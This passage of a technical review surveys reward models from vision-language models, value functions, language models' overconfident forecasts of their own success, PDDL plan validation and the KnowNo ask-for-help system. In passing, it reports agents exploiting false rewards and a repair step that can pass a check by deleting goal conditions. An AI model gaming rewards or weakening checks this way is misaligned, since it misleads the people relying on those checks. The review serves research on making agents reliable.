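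Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, give theoretical and experimental support for this asymmetry. They prove that overestimates raise an upper limit on how far the agent's policy can fall short of the best one, and that underestimates leave it unchanged. A higher limit doesn't by itself mean a worse policy. In their experiment, they started with correct rewards for subgoals and either removed some or added small false rewards elsewhere. The false rewards lowered the final score more. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards from a real vision-language model for falling off cliffs. They acknowledge that their tasks, with extremely rare rewards and long sequences of steps, may exaggerate the effect.

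An earlier study, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023), had more encouraging results. It used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to reward agents for finding and moving objects in a simulated house and for opening apps on a simulated phone. The agents never received the true reward, but it rose along with CLIP's reward. The researchers saw no collapse within their training budget, and larger versions of CLIP gave more accurate rewards and better agents.

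Several features of the study may explain the difference. The agent received a reward only when CLIP rated the goal well above a set of alternatives, and the attempt ended with the first reward, so the agent couldn't collect the same false reward repeatedly. The goals, such as an open calculator, were also easy to see. Longer training might still have led to a collapse. And since Baumli and colleagues tracked overall success, they could have missed an increase in a particular kind of failure, just as Luo and colleagues would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures if they had tracked only success.

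### Raising the bar for success

One remedy reduces false positives but misses more successes. Huang and colleagues give a reward only once per instruction, and only if the model's similarity score passes a high threshold. They use conformal prediction on the scores of known successes to set the threshold so that a chosen share of true successes should pass. They also reduce the reward for any instruction that the model marks as fulfilled suspiciously often.

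The threshold and the one-time rule improved scores by an average of 36.5% over the original rewards, across two reward models and three games. Most of the gain came from MiniGrid, a gridworld, while scores changed little in Montezuma's Revenge. The comparison with DEIR, a language-free bonus for exploring new situations, is less encouraging. The table shows the scores for one of the reward models.

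| Rewards used | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus alone | 0.17 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Bonus and original model rewards | 0.18 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Bonus and corrected model rewards | 0.27 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The full correction undid the harm in MiniGrid and made the model's rewards useful in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, the agent still performed much better without them.

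*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses an adjustable threshold, counting an attempt as a success if a vision-language model gives the answer "yes" a probability above it. Guo and colleagues found an off-the-shelf model too inaccurate, so they trained it further on labeled attempts by their own robot. The trained model selected imagined attempts, generated by a world model, for the robot to imitate. Imitating these attempts raised the robot's success rate by 11.6 percentage points, but that gain depends on the quality of the world model as well as the judge.

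Changing the instruction can help without any further training of the model. Gumbsch and colleagues' method, Demo2Reward, starts with a few demonstrations, often three. It cuts each one off at every possible moment, which gives many clips of an unfinished task and some of a finished one. One vision-language model judges the clips. A second sees some of the mistakes and rewrites the instruction, and the method keeps the new wording if it scores better on

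share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

For a task in which the robot moves a can, the tuned wording cut false positives from 26.1% to 0%, but it also cut the share of successes the model recognized from 100% to 68.8%. The score rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the model reject everything would score almost as high, at 1.000, so the method runs the search ten times and keeps the best result. Some of the resulting instructions are strange, such as one that calls a blue stick red, apparently because the model identified it as red.

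The tuned instructions raised the policies' success rates by up to 40% on four simulated tasks, while RoboReward, though trained on robot videos, produced no meaningful success. When a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot, the tuned instruction worked about as well as a hand-written success test, and after about 100 attempts it gave a 20% higher success rate than the untuned instruction. But every demonstration shows an expert doing the task correctly. The clips include unfinished attempts but no wrong objects, so the tuning doesn't train the judge to reject the failures that *CriticHack* describes.

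### Values learned from the robot's own attempts

A model can instead learn to estimate progress from robots' successes and failures. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model of that name from the company Physical Intelligence, and the method that trains it, called RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies). RECAP works in rounds:

1. The robot attempts its tasks. A person can take over by remote control when it goes wrong, and the correction becomes part of the data.
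2. A value function learns from the recorded attempts and their outcomes.
3. RECAP uses the value function to estimate each action's advantage, and turns it into a simple label: better than expected or not. It counts a person's corrections as good whatever the value function estimates.
4. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, it receives the "good" label and so favors the better actions.

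The policy can therefore learn from poor attempts as well as demonstrations, as *ExToken* (2026) points out. The design also limits how far the robot can exploit an error, because an overestimate can promote only actions already in the record. If those actions lead to failure, the outcomes of the next round count against them.

The results depend on the value function, which in RECAP is a vision-language model. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ViVa* that such models represent what is in a picture better than how a scene changes. Their model, ViVa, turns a video generator into a value function. It uses the current camera images and the robot's joint positions to predict a value and the joint positions 50 steps later. The training target for the value is the share of the attempt that remains, plus 1 if the attempt fails. Halfway through, the target is 0.5 in a successful attempt and 1.5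 in a failed one, so the model learns to tell the two apart before the end.

Lv and colleagues compared the two value functions within RECAP on a real robot.

| Method | Folding a shirt | Packing a box | Sealing a paper roll | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| RECAP, vision-language value function | 70% | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| RECAP, ViVa | 90% | 70% | 80% | 80% |

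Every success rate is a multiple of 10%. If each comes from ten trials, ViVa's lead over the other value function is five successes in 30 trials.

On the same tasks, GVL's ratings had correlations with true progress of 0.28, −0.08 and −0.10, while both trained value functions reached at least 0.74. The comparison favors the trained models because they had learned from about 20 hours of demonstrations of these tasks. A value function can also correlate well with true progress but detect mistakes poorly. In box packing, the vision-language value function had a correlation of 0.95, but when the robot made an error, its estimate moved in the right direction only 51% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 61% for ViVa. On an unfamiliar task, folding pants, ViVa responded correctly to 64% of the completed stages, compared with 40% for the vision-language value function. Lv and colleagues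 did not test whether ViVa detected errors on that task, because they consider detecting errors with new objects too difficult without much larger-scale training.

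## Forecasts of success compared with what happened

A language model that guides an agent often has to forecast from a description whether a step or a task will succeed, without the recorded attempts that a value function such as ViVa's learns from. Researchers have tested such forecasts most thoroughly by asking language models about their own work, mostly coding, where a set of tests can show whether an attempt succeeded.

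In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's largest model at the time gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. After training on trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.86. On a story-completion test, however, the same model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.61 and were much too low.

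### Forecasts before 1,140 coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) describes three experiments on harder kinds of work. The first used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read each task and gave the percentage chance that they would solve it in one attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The models wrote the programs in a separate run. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, because those models could otherwise solve the task before giving a forecast.

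Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and tended to have higher AUROC, a measure of this ability, although most of them still scored lower on it than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend within their families, so greater capability doesn't seem to guarantee better forecasts.

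### Nine contracts at a dollar each

The second experiment attached money to the forecasts. A model received nine offers of programming work, one after another. For each, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the program passed its tests and cost $1 if it failed. With a chance of success p, the expected profit from accepting is

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1).

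Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the true success rate was 50%, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A forecast of 80% for each contract implies average earnings of 60 cents per contract, or $5.40 from all nine. A model that predicted its results perfectly would accept only the half it could solve and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

To get this success rate, the researchers drew from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that none had solved. The researchers adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Each model worked through all 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of nine contracts, each solvable or not. The prompt included the earlier contracts and their results, along with a statement that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence.

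As with the ten kitchen steps, forecasts that are too high can keep a model from benefiting from its ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. A model that forecasts 90% for every solvable task and 70% for every unsolvable one earns nothing if it accepts every task with a forecast above 50%, but earns the full 50 cents per offer if it accepts only those above 80%.

Between the first contract and the ninth, profits rose considerably for GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models, mostly because they declined more work. Their AUROC rose only slightly. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, which is the ideal share. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. After eight contracts, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

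Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions made sense given the forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a threshold above which a model accepted and below which it declined, and such thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. At its threshold a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, which makes it possible to calculate how much it values gains and losses:

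p u(w + 1) + (1 − p) u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the profit so far, u(w) is the value the model places on it and p is the threshold. Suppose a model that has earned nothing accepts only above 80%. If u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1, then u(−1) has to be −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense, which explains why a small drop in their forecasts could make them decline many more contracts.

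The decisions were therefore roughly rational, but the models' stated probabilities of success were too high. The test is lenient because the researchers fitted the thresholds to the decisions afterwards. It also can't fully establish why a model declines a task after giving it a 75% chance of success. The model may be risk-averse, or its decision may reflect a lower probability than the one it states.

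### Forecasts while the work is under way

The third experiment tested whether forecasts improve once a model has started on a task. It used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs a fault in an existing software project. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls per task, and gave a new forecast after every call.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because their confidence grew quickly on the tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly caught up on the tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after the work than after the first call. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

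A forecast made halfway can also be uninformative because the agent later changes its approach. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied five open models as they searched the web to answer difficult questions. The models' stated confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end but at most 0.60 at the halfway point. On BrowseComp, one of three question sets, 87% of attempts switched to a new line of search at least once, so early confidence often concerned an approach that the agent later dropped. Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their tests than intervening midway.

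### Larger gaps in 2026

Final confidence was much less useful in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026). The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files. After a model finished a task, a fresh copy of the same model read the proposed changes and estimated the chance that they were correct. It could inspect the code but not run it. The table also shows forecasts made before the work began and forecasts from a reviewer told to look for bugs.

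| Model | True success | Forecast before the work | Forecast after the work | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Access to the finished work did not help the models separate successes from failures. Their AUROC was 0.53 to 0.64 before the attempt and 0.51 to 0.58 after it, though with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. In one example, a model estimated a 45% chance of success because it might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong. The reviewing model raised the estimate to 82% after reading a plausible solution, but the solution failed.

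A smaller average error isn't enough to make forecasts useful for deciding which attempts to stop. Three quarters of the way through each attempt, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast had fallen to 17%, below its true success rate of 27%. But forecasts had fallen about as much for successes as for failures, and AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Stopping the attempts with low forecasts would have stopped successes and failures at almost the same rate.

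In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary asked for forecasts from the task description alone. Their agents used the command line to work on two sets of tasks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Model | True success, TBLite | Forecast too high by | True success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
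| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

The two smaller models were more overconfident, mainly because they failed more often. On TBLite, the figures imply average forecasts of about 86%, 77% and 80%, which are much closer together than the true success rates. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

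Models also overestimate their success in simulated homes. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks ranging from simple gestures to chores with several parts. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or an object drop. Before starting, the models generally forecast near-complete success. Late in the attempts, they overestimated their current progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one case, after a piece of bread fell to the floor, the model concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence.

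Confidence was still informative there, with AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87 for forecasts made before the work, well above the SWE-bench Pro results. The tasks' wide range of difficulty probably helped, since it is easier to distinguish waving from a long chore than to rank 100 hard programming tasks. Yang and colleagues also reduced every model's calibration error by fitting a simple correction to past outcomes. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise recommends such a correction before treating stated confidence as a probability.

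### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tested the bug-hunting prompt as a remedy for overconfidence. An ordinary reviewer tended to look for signs that a solution was right. Prompting it to look for faults instead reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that failed. The bug-hunting reviewer identified that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the change a 25% chance.

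For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered forecasts by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so it corrected part of the bias without making the forecasts more informative. For the other two models, forecasts fell more for bad solutions than for good ones and AUROC rose, but neither difference was statistically significant. The review cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

Even the bug-hunting reviewers' forecasts were less accurate than always forecasting a model's true success rate. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.31 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5, while the constant forecast would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. A short record of past results would therefore have predicted at least the overall success rate better than the best prompt did.

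*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) reports that in tests on long, specialized tasks, more reasoning had almost no effect on how far agents overestimated their scores, while more information about the task reduced the error.

### Training confidence on outcomes

Another approach is to train an agent's stated confidence against what happens. Hathidara (October 2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, the household text environment in which DQN-Prior and SLINVIT were tested. With each action, the agent states its confidence c that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every step earns a reward of

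1 − (c − Y)².

If the true chance of success is p and the agent's forecast is c, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. Exaggeration therefore lowers the expected reward. When the true chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% earns 0.84 on average, and a forecast of 90% earns 0.35. The agent also receives its usual reward for completing the task, and four versions of the method add different terms to keep the forecasts from clustering.

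Training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version. Much of this improvement came from learning how common failure is. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but because failed attempts last longer, only 5.7% of steps came from successful ones. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration error.

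Hathidara therefore measured discrimination in several ways over the first three steps of each attempt.

| What the confidence has to separate | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Any successful attempt from any failed one | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Tasks that mostly succeed from tasks that mostly fail | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

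The agent became better at recognizing early which tasks it would fail, without completing fewer tasks. Its ability to recognize which attempt at a task was going wrong did not detectably improve. The evidence about attempts is weak because each version had only 15 to 20 tasks with both successes and failures, and Hathidara trained each version once. In TextWorld, another text environment, AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step but did not improve over whole attempts.

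Forecasts that distinguish between tasks can help a designer decide which tasks to give to the agent and which to a person. Stopping a robot that has started badly on a task it can usually do requires forecasts that distinguish between attempts at the same task.

### Forecasting another agent's success

Most of these forecasts concern a language model's own work, whereas a guide has to forecast the success of a different agent, such as a robot arm with its own policy. There is little sign that language models have special knowledge of their own abilities, so this difference may not be a serious disadvantage. In the contract experiment, the models all succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so a model could have made the full profit just by judging how hard each task was for language models in general.

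Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from a question alone whether each of the two models would answer it correctly. Neither model had an advantage in predicting its own results. A smaller model trained on the records of eight language models predicted each one's results better than a model trained only on that one's record. The skill carried over well to new language models but less well to new sets of questions.

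Two further studies agree, though they tested how well models predict their own behavior rather than their success. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), a model read a record of its past behavior, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what it did. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions of that model's behavior, based on the same record, had a correlation of 0.28. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (August 2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. Kadavath and colleagues did find a small advantage in 2022. When only one of two models could answer a question, that model's forecast was higher by about six percentage points on average.

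A model can judge another model's finished work better than that model can. When Suvarna and colleagues had models choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task, GLM-5.2 picked a successful one 65% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B itself 54%, compared with 42% for a random choice. But outside judges can be overconfident too. In a 25-task test by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5.2-Codex's solutions an average 91% chance of success, compared with 72% for its own.

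The change of environment is probably a greater obstacle than the change of agent. A language model's training data includes a lot of code and many accounts of how programs fail, but nothing about how often a particular gripper drops a particular cup. *HERAKLES* (2025) describes a system that supplies this kind of information. A language model chooses goals for a separate policy to carry out. A second copy of the language model, with a small added network, learns from the policy's recent successes and failures to estimate the policy's chance of reaching a goal from the current state. Like SayCan's feasibility values, these estimates come from the agent's own results.

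Neither Barkan and colleagues nor the 2026 studies of overconfidence compared a language model's forecasts with the results of a separate reinforcement learning agent. The tendency to forecast too high could well carry over to such an agent, since it appeared in coding, command-line work and simulated homes, but the size of the error can't, because it depends on how often the agent succeeds. A forecast of 80% for every step is 5 points too high for a robot that succeeds 75% of the time and 60 points too high for one that succeeds 20%. Only a record of the robot's attempts can show how large the error is.

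## Checking plans with a program

A forecast of success can be tested only after the outcome is known, but a program called a validator can check a plan before the agent acts. Someone must first write down what each action requires and what it changes. The validator then uses these rules to check the plan step by step. Its result doesn't depend on the language model's confidence, but it is only as accurate as the rules.

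### A tower of four blocks

Researchers usually write such rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the possible actions, with the preconditions and effects of each. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

Suppose a robot hand can hold one block at a time. Block C is on block A, and blocks A, B and D are on the table. The goal is a tower with D on A, A on B and B on C. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it.

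| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
| Put x down | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
| Unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |
| Stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |

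A state is a set of facts. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard rule for the state that follows an action:

s′ = (s − facts removed) ∪ facts added.

Suppose C starts on top of A, and a language model proposes six actions: pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, stack it on B, pick up D, and stack it on A. The validator starts from the initial state and finds that the first two actions meet their preconditions, which puts B on C. It then stops and reports that step 3 fails because A is not clear, since C is still on top of it. A correct plan first unstacks C from A and puts it on the table, then continues with the same six actions.

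*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) calls a plan executable if every action's preconditions hold when it is taken, and valid if it also ends with the goal met. The study checked plans with VAL, a widely used validator that reports the first failing step and its unmet preconditions. When GPT-4o and three other older models wrote complete plans for solvable tasks, 89% of the failures contained an action that was impossible at that point.

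### Frontier models against planners

On hard tasks, the best language models now do about as well as the best planners, programs that search for a valid plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest block-stacking task had 477 blocks. The researchers first released the study in November 2025 and have since added newer models.

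Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. VAL checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes per task. In a second version of the tasks, the researchers replaced every name with a random string, which doesn't affect a planner but removes the everyday meaning of words such as "truck".

| Planner or model | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, random names |
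|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks overall than Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planner, but the results varied widely by domain. The model solved 44 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the planner solved 23. In the Rovers domain, the model solved 16 and the planner 31.

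Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized familiar puzzles from their structure in four of the eight domains, even when all the names were random, so training on similar tasks may have helped there. But renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in those four domains and by seven in the four it never recognized, so memory of known puzzles can't explain most of its success. The language models' main disadvantage was the computing power they required. They needed clusters of specialized chips, while the planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds.

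Results are less consistent on PlanBench, an older set of planning tasks whose block problems have at most five blocks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared models planning alone with the same models writing PDDL for a planner, where further language-model calls repaired the PDDL. The updated results include two models from the current generation of tests.

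| PlanBench tasks | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with repair and planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with repair and planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Blocks with misleading names | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |

These scores are not validated; another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each plan matched a reference answer. Its scores for the same set of GPT-5.4 plans varied by up to 10 points between judgings, far too little to explain the gap between the two models. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread among models planning alone on 600 PlanBench block tasks with misleading names, where GPT-5.2 scored 6%, Claude 4.6 scored 61% and GLM-5 scored 82%.

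In the competition study, GPT-5 solved 12 of the 45 block tasks with random names, most of them presumably much larger than PlanBench's. It would be surprising if its successor were really so much worse at small tasks. Part of the spread in results probably comes from differences in the prompts and in how much the models reasoned before answering.

### The argument for proposing and checking

Early results were much worse. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, who created PlanBench, reported in 2022 and 2023 that language models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the researchers disguised the names in the tasks. Even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 solved none of the 600 block tasks with disguised names that Jiang and colleagues used.

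In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues responded to these failures by proposing LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests plans and sound checkers decide whether to accept them. A checker is sound if it accepts only valid plans. A language model's plans need checking because likely text can describe impossible actions. Prompting the model to criticize its own plan isn't enough, because the criticism can be wrong in the same way. In the group's experiments, self-criticism made plans worse, while feedback from a sound checker made them better.

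The newer scores show that language models can plan, but their plans still need an outside check. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 competition tasks. A planner that fails usually runs out of time and returns nothing, whereas a language model may return an invalid plan that reads as well as a valid one. Running the validator takes very little computation compared with producing the plan.

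In an older test of self-criticism, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had a second copy of the model review every action before the agent took it. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with this reviewer and 67% without it. The same models recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. A validator doesn't help here, because rejecting one plan doesn't prove that every other plan would fail. If the task is small enough, a planner can prove that no plan works by searching all the possibilities.

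### Sending the error back

A rejected plan is useful if the reason for the rejection reaches the model. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, set out the loop that La Malfa and colleagues use:

1. A language model turns the request into a PDDL domain and problem.
2. A planner searches for a plan.
3. A validator returns either "valid" or an error report.
4. If there is an error, a language model with a narrow task, such as correcting syntax or adding missing starting facts, revises the PDDL.
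5. The planner and validator run again, until the plan is valid or the budget runs out.

The same loop works when the model writes the plan itself. In the block example, the model can use the message that A is not clear to work out which block to move first. When a planner searches for the plan instead, the errors are in the description of the problem. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery problem that lists the package, the truck and the destination but omits a road. The planner can read the description, but the truck cannot move, and the planner's report helps the model find the missing road.

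Repair depends on how well the model can use the report. For three small models that Jiang and colleagues had already trained to write PDDL, repair added only 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points to the share of readable descriptions that the planner could solve. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) observed weak models repeating the same invalid edit until they ran out of attempts.

A repair can also hide an error without fixing it. If a planner can't reach the goal, deleting part of the goal will produce a valid plan for a different task. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) guard against this by rejecting any revision that leaves fewer goal conditions or doesn't reduce the number of errors found by deterministic checks. Across planning, logic and scheduling-type problems, this method broke 1.3% of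 the descriptions that had been correct, compared with 11.8% when a language model reviewed the descriptions instead.

### Subgoals for a learning agent

A validated plan can guide a reinforcement learning agent without controlling its movements. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a planner passes the next intermediate goal to a goal-conditioned policy, which takes both a state and a goal as input. The policy acts until it reaches the goal or fails. The planner then replans from the current state, using a model of the environment that it can update.

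The benefit comes from more frequent rewards. In the first cup example, a robot choosing among ten actions at random needed about 100,000 attempts to find the right five in a row. If it receives a reward at each of five subgoals and remembers what worked, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 50 in all. Validation ensures that the written rules allow the subgoals in that order. The invalid block plan would have rewarded the agent for trying to pick up A from under C.

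ELLM's suggestions had no such check, and some were impossible in the game. But a formal planner can fail when a goal uses different terms from the action rules. In a test on household tasks reported in *EvoPlan* (2026), a standard planner solved all 59 tasks whose goals used terms from the rules, but none of the 75 whose goals used other terms for heating, cleaning or cooling. *EvoPlan*, which uses a language model in the planning process, solved 98.5% of all the tasks.

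### When a valid plan is still wrong

If the author of the block rules leaves out the rule that a block must be clear before the hand picks it up, the rejected six-step plan passes. The validator allows the hand to take A from under C and put it on B, and it finds that D is on A, A is on B and B is on C, as required. But C is also still on A, so A, B and C rest on one another in a circle. The validator has applied the rules correctly, but the rules allow an arrangement that is impossible with real blocks.

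Language models make such mistakes often enough to matter, though the best ones now make few on simple problems. *Planetarium* (2024), which tested how well models translate English into PDDL problem files, found that 94.4% of GPT-4o's files looked valid but only 24.8% were correct. Vaccarino and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 on 300 problems. The English text was wrong for 58 of them, which leaves 242 that a model could answer.

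| Model | Correct problem files, of 242 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19% |

The two Claude models made 71 errors on the answerable problems, and all the faulty files ran without an error message, so the loop described above would have had nothing to repair. The 58 bad texts had escaped notice because the files ran and apparently nobody had read them. A fault in the benchmark's templates had produced sentences such as "The robot is at tile robot1" in half of the 6,172 floor-painting problems.

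In these tests, people supplied the action rules. If a model writes the rules too, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the rules and the goal, and plans based on that misunderstanding will pass the check. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops revising its rules as soon as any planner finds a plan for one sample problem. Finding a plan shows that the rules permit a solution, but faulty rules may permit one more easily than correct rules do.

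Laule and colleagues ran the finished plans in simulated environments whose rules the model had never seen. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the plans succeeded on 89.6% of 106 tasks, compared with 74.5% when the same model planned directly. On another 8.5% of tasks, the planner found a plan, but it failed in the environment. With Gemma 4 31B, this happened on 29.2% of tasks.

A second language-model prompt caught many of these errors by comparing the plan with the original English text, without seeing the PDDL. For example, in one domain it flagged plans that moved a ring from under another ring. Without this reviewer, the number of failed plans rose from 9 to 28. Review by a language model can help when it has a concrete plan to examine, but it is not a reliable substitute for a person. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) checked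 24 verdicts by a GPT-4.1-mini reviewer and agreed with 13. Of the 12 descriptions the reviewer had accepted, three did not match the task.

Even a description without errors covers only what its author thought to include. If the kitchen rules allow the robot to put a cup on any flat surface, a plan that leaves a full cup on a laptop is valid. Vaccarino and colleagues say omitted conditions are the main problem their own checks miss, because an omission doesn't make the program fail. A person who reads the rules, as SLINVIT's reviewer read its scoring code, has a better chance of noticing what is missing.

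Basic PDDL assumes that every permitted action succeeds, but a real gripper sometimes drops a block. If each of the eight actions in the correct tower plan succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 66% of the time. The validator would accept the plan even if each action succeeded only 5% of the time, so the robot still needs an estimate of how likely each of its skills is to succeed, such as SayCan's learned feasibility values.

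## KnowNo: robots that ask a person when they are unsure

A validator can check whether a plan follows the rules, but not whether it matches what a person meant. If the kitchen has a metal bowl and a plastic one, "place the bowl in the microwave" could mean either, and microwaving the metal one could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system from Princeton University and Google DeepMind that asks a person to choose in such cases. To decide when to ask, it uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that lets the user set a target in advance, such as completing 85% of tasks.

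### From a list of options to a question

KnowNo gives the language model a text description of the scene, the instruction and some worked examples. Each decision then takes five steps:

1. The language model writes four different candidates for the robot's next step.
2. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E.
3. The language model reads the list and gives each letter a probability of being the correct answer.
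4. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a fixed threshold.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the right one is missing. If the right answer is "not listed", the person says what to do.

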